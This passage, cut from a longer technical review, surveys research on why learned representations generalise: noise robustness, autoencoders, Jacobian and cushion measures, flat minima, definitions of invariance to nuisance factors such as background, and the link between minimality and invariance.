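1. Pick a fixed share of the pixels at random and set them to 0, which turns x into a damaged image x̃.
2. Compute the representation f(x̃) and the reconstruction z = g(f(x̃)).
3. Adjust the weights to reduce the difference between z and the undamaged x.

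For pixels with values between 0 and 1, the loss for one image is

L(x, z) = −Σ [x_k log z_k + (1 − x_k) log(1 − z_k)]

summed over the pixels k. The network can fill in a missing pixel only from the others, so it has to learn how pixels depend on each other. If a gap appears in the stroke of a handwritten digit, for example, the ink on both sides is good evidence of what belongs there. Vincent and colleagues distinguish this from adding a little noise to each pixel, which amounts to an ordinary penalty that makes the function smoother.

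Vincent and colleagues (2008) used denoising to pre-train three hidden layers one at a time, as in the procedure that Erhan and colleagues studied, and then trained the whole network on labelled, undamaged images. They trained the comparison networks the same way, but left the inputs undamaged during pre-training. On digits pasted over photographs, the test error was 16.68% with denoising and 23.00% without it. On digits that were also rotated, it was 44.49% with denoising and 51.93% without it. Denoising made no difference on rotated digits with plain backgrounds, and the denoising networks were slightly worse at telling convex shapes from non-convex ones.

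Learning to fill in missing pixels evidently doesn't produce a general resistance to noise. On digits with a background of random pixels, the task closest to pure noise, denoising reduced the error only from 11.28% to 10.38%, while a deep belief network, which is pre-trained differently, reached 6.73%.

Rifai, Vincent and colleagues (2011), in *Contractive Auto-Encoders*, replaced the random damage with a direct penalty on how fast the representation changes. The Jacobian J_f(x) is the table of derivatives of every unit of the representation with respect to every pixel, and its squared norm ‖J_f(x)‖² is the sum of their squares. The loss for one image is

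L(x, g(f(x))) + λ‖J_f(x)‖²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A representation that never changed would bring the penalty to zero, but nobody could reconstruct the image from it. The best compromise is to respond to the directions in which the training images vary and to ignore the rest, much as Bengio and colleagues recommended for representations that have to shrink.

When s is the logistic function, the penalty also pushes units towards 0 or 1. A unit with activation h adds (h(1 − h))² times the sum of its squared weights to the penalty, and the first factor falls from 0.0625 at h = 0.5 to about 0.002 at h = 0.95. On MNIST, 86% of the contractive autoencoder's units ended up below 0.05 or above 0.95, compared with 50% for a plain autoencoder.

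Rifai and colleagues pre-trained a layer of 1,000 units with each of several methods, measured the Jacobian norm, and then trained the network on labels.

| Autoencoder | MNIST error | MNIST norm (×10⁻⁴) | Grey CIFAR-10 error | Grey CIFAR-10 norm (×10⁻⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractive | 1.14% | 0.73 | 47.86% | 2.40 |
| Denoising, Gaussian noise | 1.18% | 0.86 | 54.81% | 4.94 |
| Denoising, missing pixels | 1.57% | 7.87 | 49.03% | 4.85 |
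| Plain, with a penalty on large weights | 1.68% | 5.00 | 55.03% | 34.9 |
| Plain | 1.78% | 17.5 | 55.47% | 44.9 |

Models with lower norms generally have lower errors, but the relationship is loose. On the grey version of CIFAR-10, the two denoising autoencoders have almost the same norm, but their errors differ by nearly six points. The autoencoder with a weight penalty has seven times the norm of the Gaussian denoising autoencoder and almost the same error. With so few models, it's hard to separate the effect of the norm from other differences between the methods.

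Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, compared sensitivity to noise with generalisation on a much larger scale. They trained thousands of fully connected networks with different widths, depths, activation functions and optimisers, and kept essentially only those that fitted their training data perfectly. They measured sensitivity by the norm of the Jacobian J of the whole network, from pixels to class probabilities. If every pixel receives independent Gaussian noise with a small variance ε, the expected squared change in the probabilities is about ε‖J‖². On all four image datasets, networks with a smaller average Jacobian norm on test images tended to have a smaller generalisation gap.

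Some experiments compared pairs of networks that differed in one respect, such as true or random labels, or small batches or the full training set at each step. In each pair, the network that generalised better was also less sensitive to small changes in its input. The networks were much less sensitive near the training images than elsewhere in pixel space, so they had not become smooth everywhere.

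The Jacobian norm is a flawed measure of robustness because it depends on the class probabilities. Novak and colleagues derive that if a network assigns probability p to the correct class, the Jacobian for that class is roughly proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0099 at both p = 0.99 and p = 0.01. By this measure, a network that is confidently wrong about an image therefore looks as stable as one that is confidently right. Some misclassified images did have norms many orders of magnitude below those of correctly classified ones.

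Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran (2020), in *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity*, found a correlation of only 0.116 between Novak and colleagues' norm and the test loss of VGG and ResNet networks, two standard convolutional designs. When they instead added noise to the image and measured the variance of the change in the raw class scores, before the network converts them to probabilities, the correlation with test loss was 0.648. In a second experiment, with networks trained on part of CIFAR-10, it was 0.97.

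Doubling every raw score leaves the predictions unchanged, but it quadruples this measure of sensitivity and roughly doubles the test loss, as Forouzesh and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the correlation between the two may therefore come from the size of the scores and have little to do with accuracy. Forouzesh and colleagues also found that a network's sensitivity before training correlated with its test loss after training. This helps in choosing an architecture, but it suggests that the architecture and starting weights may affect both sensitivity and loss, so low sensitivity may not cause the low loss.

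### Noise in the activations

In *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018) added Gaussian noise to the input of one layer of a 19-layer VGG network trained on CIFAR-10. The noise vector was 10% as long as the layer's normal input. The noise's effect, relative to the size of the activations, shrank rapidly as the signal passed through the later layers.

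A layer can be robust to noise because its weight matrix stretches some directions of its input and shrinks others. The singular values are the stretching factors. Suppose a layer has 100 inputs and 100 outputs, with one singular value of 10 and 99 of 0.1. The signal has length 1 and lies along the direction that the layer stretches tenfold. The noise has length 0.1 and spreads evenly over all 100 directions, with 0.01 in each.

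The signal leaves the layer with length 10. The noise leaves with a length of 0.1 along the strong direction and 0.001 along each of the other 99, for a total length of about 0.1005. The noise therefore falls from 10% of the signal's length at the input to about 1% at the output. If the signal had instead lain along one of the weak directions, it would have shrunk to 0.1, about the same length as the noise.

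Arora and colleagues measure this alignment with the layer cushion. For a layer with weight matrix A, it is the largest number μ such that

μ ‖A‖_F ‖v‖ ≤ ‖Av‖

for the vector v that each training example sends into the layer. Here ‖A‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, about 10.05 in the example. The cushion is then 10/10.05, or about 0.995, when the signal lies along the strong direction, and about 0.01 when it lies along a weak one. A layer that stretches all 100 directions equally has a cushion of 0.1 and leaves the relative noise unchanged.

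A large cushion also means that a layer needs fewer numbers to describe it. The argument goes as follows:

1. Before seeing any training data, draw k random tables of +1s and −1s, each the same shape as A.
2. For each table, multiply its entries by the matching entries of A and add up the products. Store only this one number per table.
3. Rebuild an approximate A by multiplying each table by its stored number and averaging the results. The error behaves like Gaussian noise. Along any one output direction, it is at most about ε‖A‖_F‖v‖, where k grows as 1/ε².
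4. Compare the error with the signal. By the definition of the cushion, the ratio is at most ε/μ. Keeping the ratio fixed therefore takes a number of tables proportional to 1/μ², so doubling the cushion cuts the storage to a quarter.
5. Follow the error upwards. The later layers shrink it in the same way, which a similar quantity called the interlayer cushion measures, so the approximation can be cruder still.
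6. Count the stored numbers. Suppose the compressed network has q of them, each with r possible values, and its class scores on all m training images stay within a margin γ of the original scores. Then, with high probability,

error of the compressed network on new data ≤ share of training images that the original classifies with a margin below γ + O(√(q log r / m))

The bound covers the compressed network, but the original may behave differently on new data. Extending it to the original would require proving that the original network is as stable on all inputs as it is on the training images. Arora and colleagues left this to future work.

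The bound is also too loose to explain the size of the gap. By Arora and colleagues' count, which ignores depth and logarithmic factors, several of the later layers of the VGG network need only 1% to 3% of their parameters. But the sixth layer needs about 3.5 million, almost six times as many as it has. Dividing 3.5 million by the 50,000 training images and taking the square root gives about 8, so the formula permits an error far above 100%. Earlier bounds of this type were looser by many orders of magnitude.

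The cushion is more informative than the bound. It rose sharply during training, especially in the later layers, where most of the parameters are. Arora and colleagues also trained two copies of AlexNet, a convolutional network, one on true CIFAR-10 labels and one on shuffled labels. Both fitted their training data perfectly, but their accuracy on held-out images was 77.22% and 9.86% respectively. The cushion was larger in the network trained on true labels, so it differs between the two networks, while parameter count and training error do not. However, this is only one pair of networks, and the difference does not show that the cushion causes generalisation.

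### Noise in the weights

A minimum of the training loss is flat if the loss stays low when the weights change slightly, and sharp if the loss rises steeply. The argument that flat minima generalise dates from the 1990s and again relies on compression. If the weights tolerate noise, one can round them and store them in fewer bits, and networks that need fewer bits have a smaller upper bound on the gap between training and test error.

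*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) tested this idea alongside many alternatives. The researchers trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers, varying seven settings: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, weight penalty and optimiser. They computed more than 40 measures that had been proposed as predictors of the generalisation gap.

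Jiang and colleagues scored each measure by comparing pairs of networks and checking whether the one with the higher value also had the larger generalisation gap. The score, Kendall's τ, is the share of pairs that agree minus the share that disagree, so it runs from −1 to 1. A measure can score well for a poor reason, since one that captured only a network's depth would get 0.362. To address this, they also computed τ within groups of networks that differed in a single setting and averaged the results over the groups and settings. The depth-only measure gets 0.11 on this stricter score.

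Measures of how much the loss rises when the weights move correlated best overall with the generalisation gap. They include PAC-Bayesian measures, which come from bounds on the error of a network with random noise added to its weights. The product of the layers' largest singular values, which is the most that the network could stretch any input, had a strong negative correlation with the gap. A well-known bound predicts the opposite, that larger values mean worse generalisation. This fits Arora and colleagues' view that the worst case is far too pessimistic, because real signals and typical noise do not travel along the same directions. *Evaluation of Complexity Measures for Deep Learning Generalization in Medical Image Analysis* (2021) also found that flatness measures correlated best overall, in a version that scales the noise to the size of the weights. But many measures of different types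 failed for at least one pair of groups of networks.

Scaling the noise matters because of an objection in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017). Many networks use units that output max(0, x). If you multiply the weights going into a layer of these units by a positive number and divide the weights coming out by the same number, the network computes the same function.

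A network with two weights can have minima of very different sharpness that make identical predictions. Suppose it computes b · max(0, a·x) and its only training example is x = 1 with target 1, so that the squared loss is (ab − 1)². The settings a = 1, b = 1 and a = 0.1, b = 10 both have zero loss and make the same prediction on every input. Adding 0.05 to a raises the loss to 0.0025 in the first network and to 0.25 in the second. By making a smaller still and setting b = 1/a, we can make the minimum as sharp as we like without changing any prediction.

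Dinh and colleagues proved that the same is true of the curvature of the loss in networks with a hidden layer of this kind. Another definition measures flatness by the volume of the connected region in which the loss stays low. Under this definition every minimum is infinitely flat, because the rescaled copies of a network form an infinitely long curve of equally good settings.

The objection shows that raw sharpness does not determine generalisation, but it does not refute Jiang and colleagues' finding. Ordinary training rarely produces such lopsided weights, so sharpness can still be useful for comparing the networks that people actually train. One repair is to make the noise proportional to each weight. In the example, raising a by 5% gives a loss of 0.0025 in both networks.

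### Accurate networks that are more sensitive to noise

Evidence from convolutional networks goes directly against the idea that good networks ignore noise in the input. Tomasini, Petrini and colleagues (2022), in *How Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Lose Spatial Information With Training*, measured the sensitivity of a network, or of one of its layers, as

G = average of ‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖² / average of ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖²

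where η is white noise, meaning independent random changes to the pixels, and x₁ and x₂ are two randomly chosen test images. Across a range of architectures on CIFAR-10, networks with higher G had lower test error. The networks acquired this sensitivity during training. The pattern persisted when Tomasini and colleagues added white noise to the training images, so it isn't simply a result of training on clean pictures. What the more accurate networks resisted was small smooth deformations of the image.

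They traced the extra sensitivity to pooling, which these networks partly learn by making the weights within a filter nearly equal. Averaging over a patch makes the exact position of a feature matter less, but it doesn't fully cancel noise, because units that output max(0, x) have already set to zero the negative errors that would offset the positive ones. In a blank part of the image, noise with standard deviation σ then has an average of about 0.4σ, which no amount of averaging removes.

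A signal confined to a few pixels gets weaker as the network spreads it over a larger patch. Tomasini and colleagues analysed this in a simple task in which each image contains two bright pixels and the label depends on the distance between them. In this task, the sensitivity to noise, G, grows in proportion to the size of the patch. Spreading the signal makes the representation tolerate small movements but also makes it more sensitive to noise.

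This result seems to contradict Forouzesh and colleagues, who found that networks with lower sensitivity had lower test loss. The difference may come from scaling. Tomasini and colleagues divide sensitivity by the typical distance between two images' scores, which cancels any change in the overall size of the scores, and they measure test error instead of test loss. Novak and colleagues' result is easier to reconcile with this one because it concerns fully connected networks and very small noise.

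The conflict with Arora and colleagues is also smaller than it looks. They add noise to the activations of an intermediate layer and compare it with the length of the activation vector. Tomasini and colleagues add noise to the pixels, so it passes through every stage of pooling, and they compare it with the distance between the vectors of two images. If all images share a large common component, the same noise can be small by the first measure and large by the second.

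### Measures that change while accuracy does not

The measures themselves can also be unreliable. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, and tracked the path norm, which combines the weights along every path from input to output. Dinh and colleagues' rescaling does not change the path norm, so it ought to be one of the more reliable measures.

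With one common optimiser, the norm started at about 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam, another optimiser, at the same learning rate, it was close to 0.1 and had no consistent trend. Reducing Adam's learning rate tenfold brought the norm back to between 100,000 and a million, and it again fell as data increased. The test error barely changed across these runs. In other runs, the norm drifted down with the first optimiser and up with Adam even after the network had fitted every training example.

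A PAC-Bayesian measure of the type that Jiang and colleagues ranked highly was less sensitive to such choices. However, it gave almost the same values for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, although networks make far more errors on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. This is compatible with Jiang and colleagues' finding, because tolerance to weight noise can help to rank networks trained on one dataset without explaining why one dataset is harder than another. An explanation of generalisation should account for differences between datasets as well as between networks.

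Zhang and Louis also examined the tight compression bounds published in 2022. Most of the error bound came from the compressed network's errors on its training images. The complexity term barely changed as the training set grew, on both CIFAR-10 and MNIST. Such a bound may reflect the compression scheme more than the reasons the original network generalises.

Zhang and Louis agree that the choice of optimiser changes what a network learns, and that a good measure should respond to it. They object to measures that change a lot while the predictions barely change. They prove that, for networks whose outputs don't depend on the overall scale of the weights, two training schedules can produce the same function at every step while the weights in one grow enormously. Any measure that depends on the size of the weights then grows too.

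Zhang and Louis find a bound that ranks the three datasets correctly. It depends on the probability that a network with random weights would fit the training data, which they estimate with a Gaussian process, without training the network. So on these small datasets, some broad trends in generalisation can be predicted without a learned representation. The method cannot capture the effects of feature learning, which they expect to matter more on other data.

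### Which kind of robustness survives

General resistance to random pixel changes does not explain why learned representations generalise, because more accurate convolutional networks can be more sensitive to these changes. Flatness, or how little the loss rises when noise is added to the weights, is still useful for comparing similar networks on one dataset, provided that the noise is scaled to the size of the weights.

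The best remaining candidate is stability relative to the signal inside the network. Trained layers amplify the directions that carry the data more than they amplify typical noise. The layer cushion measures this, and it avoids Dinh and colleagues' objection because multiplying a layer's weights by a constant changes both sides of its definition equally. It also distinguishes networks trained on true labels from those trained on shuffled labels. But the path norm passes the same rescaling test and is still unreliable, so the cushion would need testing across many optimisers and datasets before we could rely on it. No experiment here changes the cushion alone and measures the effect on accuracy.

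Even a well-supported version would have a narrow scope, because the cushion depends on the training images. In the example with 100 directions, a signal along a weak direction leaves the layer no larger than the noise. If images from a shifted distribution differ from each other mainly along directions that the training data hardly used, the network may not be stable to noise on those images.

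## What it means to be invariant to a nuisance factor

Pixel noise is small and random, but a nuisance factor can change most of an image systematically. Moving a cow from a meadow to a beach changes almost all of a photograph of it but not the correct label. Researchers agree that a good representation should ignore such changes, but they have defined "ignore" in several ways. Even when an image has only two features, a representation can be invariant under one definition and not under another.

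### Invariance to transformations

One definition covers transformations that can be combined and undone, such as rotations. Mathematicians call such a set a group. A representation f is invariant to a group G if

f(gx) = f(x) for every input x and every transformation g in G

*In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes invariance from equivariance, f(gx) = g f(x), where transforming the input by g transforms the output correspondingly. When an image is rotated, the boxes that an object detector draws should rotate with it, but the label "dog" should not change. Invariance is the special case in which every g leaves the output unchanged. An invariant representation discards the factor, whereas an equivariant one can keep it, as a disentangled one does. Nobody knows in advance how a rotation should act on 1,024 activations, so some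 methods, such as the one in *Soft Task-Aware Routing of Experts for Equivariant Representation Learning* (2025), learn that mapping along with the representation.

If a network's features are invariant, so is everything computed from them, but its predictions can be invariant even when its features are not. For example, if mirroring an image swaps the activations of two units, the features change, but a readout that gives both units the same weight produces the same score.

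Many nuisance changes do not form a group because they cannot be undone. For example, when an object hides half of a cow, that half of the image is lost. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) uses a broader condition. Let X(z) be the input as it would have been if factor Z had taken the value z and all else had stayed the same. Counterfactual invariance to Z means that swapping one value of Z for another never changes the prediction, so f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) whichever two values one compares. This condition covers any change of background, but it is impossible to check on ordinary data, which contain only one version of each photograph.

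### The constant representation

A representation that maps every image to the same vector is invariant to every factor, but it is useless, so any definition of a good representation needs a second requirement besides invariance.

One candidate for what a representation needs besides invariance is selectivity, since a constant is invariant but doesn't distinguish between images. The orbit of an image is the set of all its transformed versions. *Unsupervised Learning of Invariant Representations in Hierarchical Architectures* (2013) looks for a signature that is the same throughout an orbit and different for different orbits. *On Invariance and Selectivity in Representation Learning* (2015) obtains both properties by treating the orbit as a probability distribution over images, which no transformation in the group changes.

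That distribution has too many dimensions to estimate directly, but comparisons with fixed templates can be used instead. For example, suppose an image has three pixels in a ring, with values 3, 1, 0, and the transformations are shifts around the ring. Multiplying each shifted version by the template 1, 2, 0, pixel by pixel, and adding up gives 5, 1 and 6. Shifting the image first only changes the order of these results, so the set {1, 5, 6} is invariant. The mirror image 3, 0, 1 is not a shift of the original, and it gives {2, 3, 7}. The template 1, 0, 0 would have given {0, 1, 3} for both images, which is why the method needs several templates.

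A classifier doesn't need full selectivity, since it may treat all cows alike. But even modest invariance can discard too much information. If heavy cropping can reduce a beach photograph and a desert photograph to the same patch of sand, a representation that is exactly invariant to cropping must give both photographs the same vector. *Post-Training Augmentation Invariance* (2025) therefore requires invariance only to "collision-free" changes, which never make two different inputs coincide. Requiring equivariance only partly protects against losing information. According to *Soft Equivariance Regularization for Invariant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026), an equivariance loss generally penalises a representation that ignores the transformation, but not one that has the same value at every image position.

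A network can be nearly invariant to a nuisance factor without having learned to ignore it. Kvinge and colleagues found that networks with random weights can be more invariant than trained ones. They also suspect that trained networks sometimes look invariant on images from a very different domain only because they respond weakly to anything in those images.

### Independence from a nuisance

Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, define nuisances and invariance using mutual information, I. A factor n that affects the input is a nuisance for the label y if I(y;n) = 0, and a representation z is invariant to n if I(z;n) = 0. When exact invariance is not possible, they call a sufficient representation maximally insensitive to n if no other sufficient representation has a lower I(z;n), and they relate this property to minimality.

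The condition f(gx) = f(x) is sometimes presented as the special case of I(z;g) = 0 in which the nuisance is a group, but the two conditions can differ. Suppose an arrow starts in one of four directions, each equally likely, and is then rotated by a random number g of quarter turns. Its final direction is independent of g, so a representation z that stores this direction has I(z;g) = 0. But another quarter turn always changes z, so f(gx) = f(x) fails. Independence is a property of the whole distribution, whereas f(gx) = f(x) must hold for each image.

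The statistical definition is broad enough to split any input into a label and a nuisance. Achille and Soatto prove that, for any discrete label, one can find a variable n that carries no information about y and a fixed function f that computes the input exactly from the two: x = f(y, n). The construction is short:

1. Give each possible input its own real number, so that x becomes a single number. This loses no information.
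2. For each label y, let F_y(t) be the share of inputs with that label whose number is below t.
3. Draw n uniformly between 0 and 1, whatever the label.
4. Output the input at which F_y reaches n, which is x = F_y⁻¹(n). Among inputs with label y, this reproduces the right distribution.

The nuisance n is the input's percentile among inputs with the same label. It combines lighting, pose and everything else that the label doesn't determine, so it need not be anything a person would recognise. A cat and a dog that are both at the 30th percentile may have nothing else in common.

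### Shape and background

Suppose a photograph shows a cow or a camel with equal probability and has only two features. The shape S always equals the label Y. The background B, grass or sand, agrees with the label 90% of the time. Shape alone is an ideal representation, because it predicts the label perfectly and does not change when someone swaps the background.

Shape nevertheless fails the test of plain independence. The uncertainty of a yes-or-no variable with probability p is H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits, and H(0.1) is 0.47. Knowing the shape therefore tells us

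I(S;B) = 1 − H(0.1) = 0.53 bits

about the background. Any representation that identifies the animal must share at least this much with the background, so the only way to reach zero is to lose information about the label.

Achille and Soatto's definition avoids the problem because the background also shares 0.53 bits with the label, so it does not count as a nuisance. In their decomposition, the nuisance is whether the background is unusual for the animal. This happens 10% of the time for both cows and camels, and shape holds no information about it.

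Class-conditional invariance, I(z;n|y) = 0, requires that the representation carry no information about the nuisance factor, here the background, within each class. Shape meets this condition because it is the same for every cow and the same for every camel. A representation that keeps both shape and background does not, since I(z;B|Y) = H(0.1) = 0.47 bits.

The right test for invariance depends on whether the label causes the input or the input causes the label. Veitch and colleagues prove that if the label causes the input, as an animal's species causes its appearance, every counterfactually invariant predictor is independent of the nuisance factor within each class. If the input causes the label, and a hidden common cause links the label to the factor, such a predictor is instead independent of the factor overall.

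In a simplified version of their product-review example, a review's text influences whether readers vote it helpful. Half of the reviews are clearly written and, independently, half are about books. All book reviews are positive and all others are negative. Book buyers vote generously, so a review counts as helpful if it is clear or about a book. Clarity is a good feature and is independent of sentiment. But among helpful reviews, every unclear one is positive, while only half of the clear ones are, so clarity fails the class-conditional test.

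The two conditions are generally incompatible, and enforcing the wrong one can throw away useful information. Veitch and colleagues point out that the same choice arises in debates about fairness. When the factor is sex or race, plain independence is demographic parity (each group gets favourable predictions at the same rate) and the class-conditional version is equalised odds (each group has the same error rates). Both conditions are necessary for invariance but not sufficient, because a representation can be independent of a factor and still respond to it, as the arrow shows.

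### When shape is less reliable

In the first version of the example, the background is unnecessary because shape determines the label. Now suppose that shape matches the label only 80% of the time, perhaps because many photographs are blurred, and that its errors are independent of the background's. When the two features disagree, the background is right 69% of the time, so the best classifier always follows it and scores 90%. Then suppose the background starts to match the label only 10% of the time, as it might if someone photographed cows on beaches and camels in meadows.

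| Representation | Bits about the label | Bits shared with the background | Bits shared within a class | Same best predictor after the shift? | Best training classifier, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes | 50% → 50% |
| Shape | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0 | yes | 80% → 80% |
| Background | 0.53 | 1 | 0.47 | no | 90% → 10% |
| Both | 0.64 | 1 | 0.47 | no | 90% → 10% |

The information columns describe the training distribution. A sufficient representation must keep all 0.64 bits, so it must keep the background. The background is still not a nuisance by Achille and Soatto's definition, and a network that relies on it is doing what sufficiency requires. Their definitions suit new data from the same distribution but don't protect against this shift.

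No definition based on the training distribution alone could identify background as the nuisance factor. Shape and background are both noisy copies of the label, with 20% of values flipped for shape and 10% for background, so background is the better predictor. The class-conditional test gives the right answer only because we specified which factor to ignore. If we had specified shape, a representation that encoded only background would have passed.

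Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, define a nuisance almost in the opposite way to Achille and Soatto, as a variable that correlates with the label and whose relation to the label changes between distributions. The proportions of the labels stay fixed, and so does the way label and nuisance together produce the input. They then consider a distribution in which label and nuisance are independent, for example one where cows are as likely as penguins to stand on snow.

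Breaking the correlation between the nuisance and the label is not always enough. Puli and colleagues give an example in which a feature is the sum of the label, the nuisance and some noise. When the nuisance is unrelated to the label, this feature rises with the label and looks useful. In a distribution where the nuisance averages minus twice the label, it falls as the label rises. They therefore require that, on the balanced data, the nuisance adds no information about the label once the representation is known. They prove that a predictor built on such a representation does at least as well as one that ignores the input, on every distribution in the family.

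This still requires someone to name the nuisance, whereas *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) needs only data from several environments, such as different countries or hospitals. Under its definition, a representation Φ is invariant if the same readout on top of it is optimal in every environment. For the usual losses, this means that the expected label given the representation, E[Y | Φ(X) = h], is the same in every environment for every value h that the environments share. In the example, the chance of a cow given a cow shape is 80% both before and after the shift, while the chance given a grass background falls from 90% to 10%. Researchers still extend the training methods based on this definition, as in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025).

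A constant predictor also passes here, at least while cows and camels stay equally common, so the definition must also require low error. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, analysed almost the same two-feature problem. In their training data, shape gives the wrong label 25% of the time and colour gives the wrong label 10% or 20% of the time. Only two predictors are invariant across all possible strengths of the colour link, one that always outputs zero and one that uses shape alone. The best predictor on the training data follows colour, so when colour is wrong 90% of the time, the predictor is too. Its squared loss is then 0.985, compared with 0.5 for always outputting zero.

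Real networks can also rely on a nuisance factor when it predicts the label. Arjovsky and colleagues coloured MNIST digits red or green so that, in training, the digit agreed with the label 75% of the time and the colour agreed 80% or 90% of the time. An ordinary network scored 87.4% on the training environments but 17.1% when colour agreed with the label 10% of the time. A network that saw the same digits in grey scored 73.0%, close to the 75% maximum for a network that uses only the digit's shape.

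This last definition usefully allows some representations that class-conditional independence rules out. Suppose one country has a higher proportion of calves among its cows than another. A representation that distinguishes calves from adult cows then has a different distribution among cows in the two countries, so it is not independent of the country within the class. But a calf is a cow in both countries, and the best predictor does not change. If class-conditional independence does hold, and each label is equally common in every environment, Bayes' rule implies that the best predictor is also the same in every environment.

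Requiring plain independence from the environment can do real damage. Arjovsky and colleagues consider two environments in which 50% and 90% of the labels are positive. If the representation has the same distribution in both, the classifier must predict "positive" equally often in both. One that is perfect in the first environment therefore gets at most 60% in the second. (They give the ceiling as 20%, but 50% of the predictions can be correct positives and another 10% correct negatives.)

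The main weakness of the same-predictor definition is that it depends on which environments we have. If background agrees with the label 90% of the time in every training environment, background satisfies the definition. Splitting one dataset at random doesn't help, since both halves follow the same distribution, and splitting it by an arbitrary variable can create new spurious correlations.

### Excessive invariance

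A network can also ignore changes that matter. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) calls a change to an image a nuisance if a reference judge, such as a person, would give the image the same label before and after, and semantic if the judge would change the label. Invariance is excessive when a semantic change does not alter the network's activations.

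To find such changes they built an invertible network, which turns an image into an equally long list of numbers and can run backwards. The first numbers in the list are the class scores, 1,000 of them for ImageNet, and the classifier never uses the rest. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Compute the list for image A and keep the class scores.
2. Compute the list for image B and keep everything else.
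3. Join the two parts and run the network backwards to get a new image.

The new image looks like image B, but the network gives it exactly the same class probabilities as image A. The network was not unusually weak, since its ImageNet error was 29.5%, slightly lower than ResNet-18's 30.4%. Gradient descent also found similar images for an ordinary 152-layer ResNet. These images show how little of an image's content the scores depend on, but because they are artificial combinations, they do not show how often the problem affects ordinary photographs.

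Jacobsen and colleagues blame the standard training loss, cross-entropy, which rewards the network for class scores that are informative about the label. Once one feature predicts the label, the loss doesn't push the network to use the others. They tested this by adding to each MNIST training digit a single pixel whose position revealed the class. A ResNet reached zero training error, but its error was 73.8% on digits without the pixel. When they instead gave each class its own background texture and shuffled the textures at test time, the error was 87.8%, close to the 90% expected from guessing.

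The definitions based on one distribution do not rule out a representation that stores only the planted pixel's position. This representation is sufficient and minimal. Because it is a function of the label, it is independent of every nuisance in Achille and Soatto's sense, and within each class it is independent of every factor, including the digit's shape. It fails only when the comparison includes an environment without the pixel.

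To fix this, Jacobsen and colleagues added a second classifier that tries to predict the label from the unused numbers, and trained the network to make it fail. This forces label information into the class scores. With the same invertible architecture, the change cut the error from 57.1% to 34.7% on digits without the pixel, and from 73.7% to 60.0% with shuffled textures. Both errors are still very high for MNIST.

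Training for robustness can make a classifier more likely to miss edits that change an image's true class. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that classifiers trained to keep their predictions under any pixel change up to a fixed size were more vulnerable to such edits than classifiers without that training. Some of the edits were smaller than the size limit, so the training had taught the network to ignore them even though they changed the class.

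## From discarding information to generalising

The network that relied on a planted pixel failed because it had discarded the shapes of the digits. Yet one well-known explanation of generalisation depends on discarding information. On this view, the representation keeps what the input reveals about the label and loses most of the rest, which leaves little room for memorising accidents of the training set. The argument needs four claims:

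1. A sufficient representation is invariant to nuisance factors exactly when it is minimal.
2. Narrow layers, noise and depth push a network towards a minimal representation.
3. A network whose weights hold little information about the training set has a nearly minimal representation.
4. A network that compresses its input in this way has a small generalisation gap.

Achille and Soatto proved the claim about invariance. They also made a good case for the claims about layers and weights, though under restrictive conditions. The claim about the generalisation gap is false in its original form, and researchers have recently tried to repair it.

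### Invariance and minimality

Take an input x with label y, a nuisance n that is independent of the label, and a sufficient representation z, so that I(z;y) = I(x;y). The theorem limits how much z can hold about the nuisance:

I(z;n) ≤ I(z;x) − I(x;y)

The right-hand side is all the information that z holds about the input, minus the part that concerns the label. The proof has five steps:

1. The label and the nuisance affect z only through x, and computing z from x cannot add information. So I(z;y,n) ≤ I(z;x), where the left side is what z tells us about the label and the nuisance together.
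2. Information about a pair is the information about one member plus the information about the other once we know the first: I(z;y,n) = I(z;n) + I(z;y|n).
3. Together these give I(z;n) ≤ I(z;x) − I(z;y|n).
4. The nuisance is independent of the label, so H(y|n) = H(y). Learning n as well as z cannot increase the uncertainty about y, so H(y|z,n) ≤ H(y|z). Therefore I(z;y|n) = H(y) − H(y|z,n) ≥ H(y) − H(y|z) = I(z;y).
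5. Because z is sufficient, I(z;y) = I(x;y), which gives the bound.

Suppose a picture shows a yes-or-no label under one of eight kinds of lighting, with all 16 combinations equally likely. The picture carries 4 bits, one of them about the label. A representation that keeps the label and whether the light is bright or dim holds 2 bits, so it can share at most 1 bit with any nuisance. A representation that keeps only the label shares no information with any nuisance.

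The bound shows that minimal representations are invariant. For the converse, Achille and Soatto use the percentile nuisance from their decomposition of the input into label and nuisance. Since y and n together determine x, step 1 becomes an equality, and

I(z;n) = I(z;x) − I(x;y) − ε

The residual ε = I(z;y|n) − I(x;y) lies between 0 and H(y|x), the uncertainty about the label that remains after seeing the input. If the input determines the label, ε is zero and all surplus information in z is about this nuisance. The residual is usually small, but it matters when the input leaves the label uncertain. In that case, the theorem guarantees only that a minimal representation is about as insensitive to nuisances as a sufficient one can be.

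A network can ignore lighting completely without being minimal, because it may still keep other information the task doesn't need. The theorem does not cover spurious features, because they are not independent of the label. When shape predicted the label correctly only 80% of the time, a minimal sufficient representation had to keep information about the background.

### Layers that lose information

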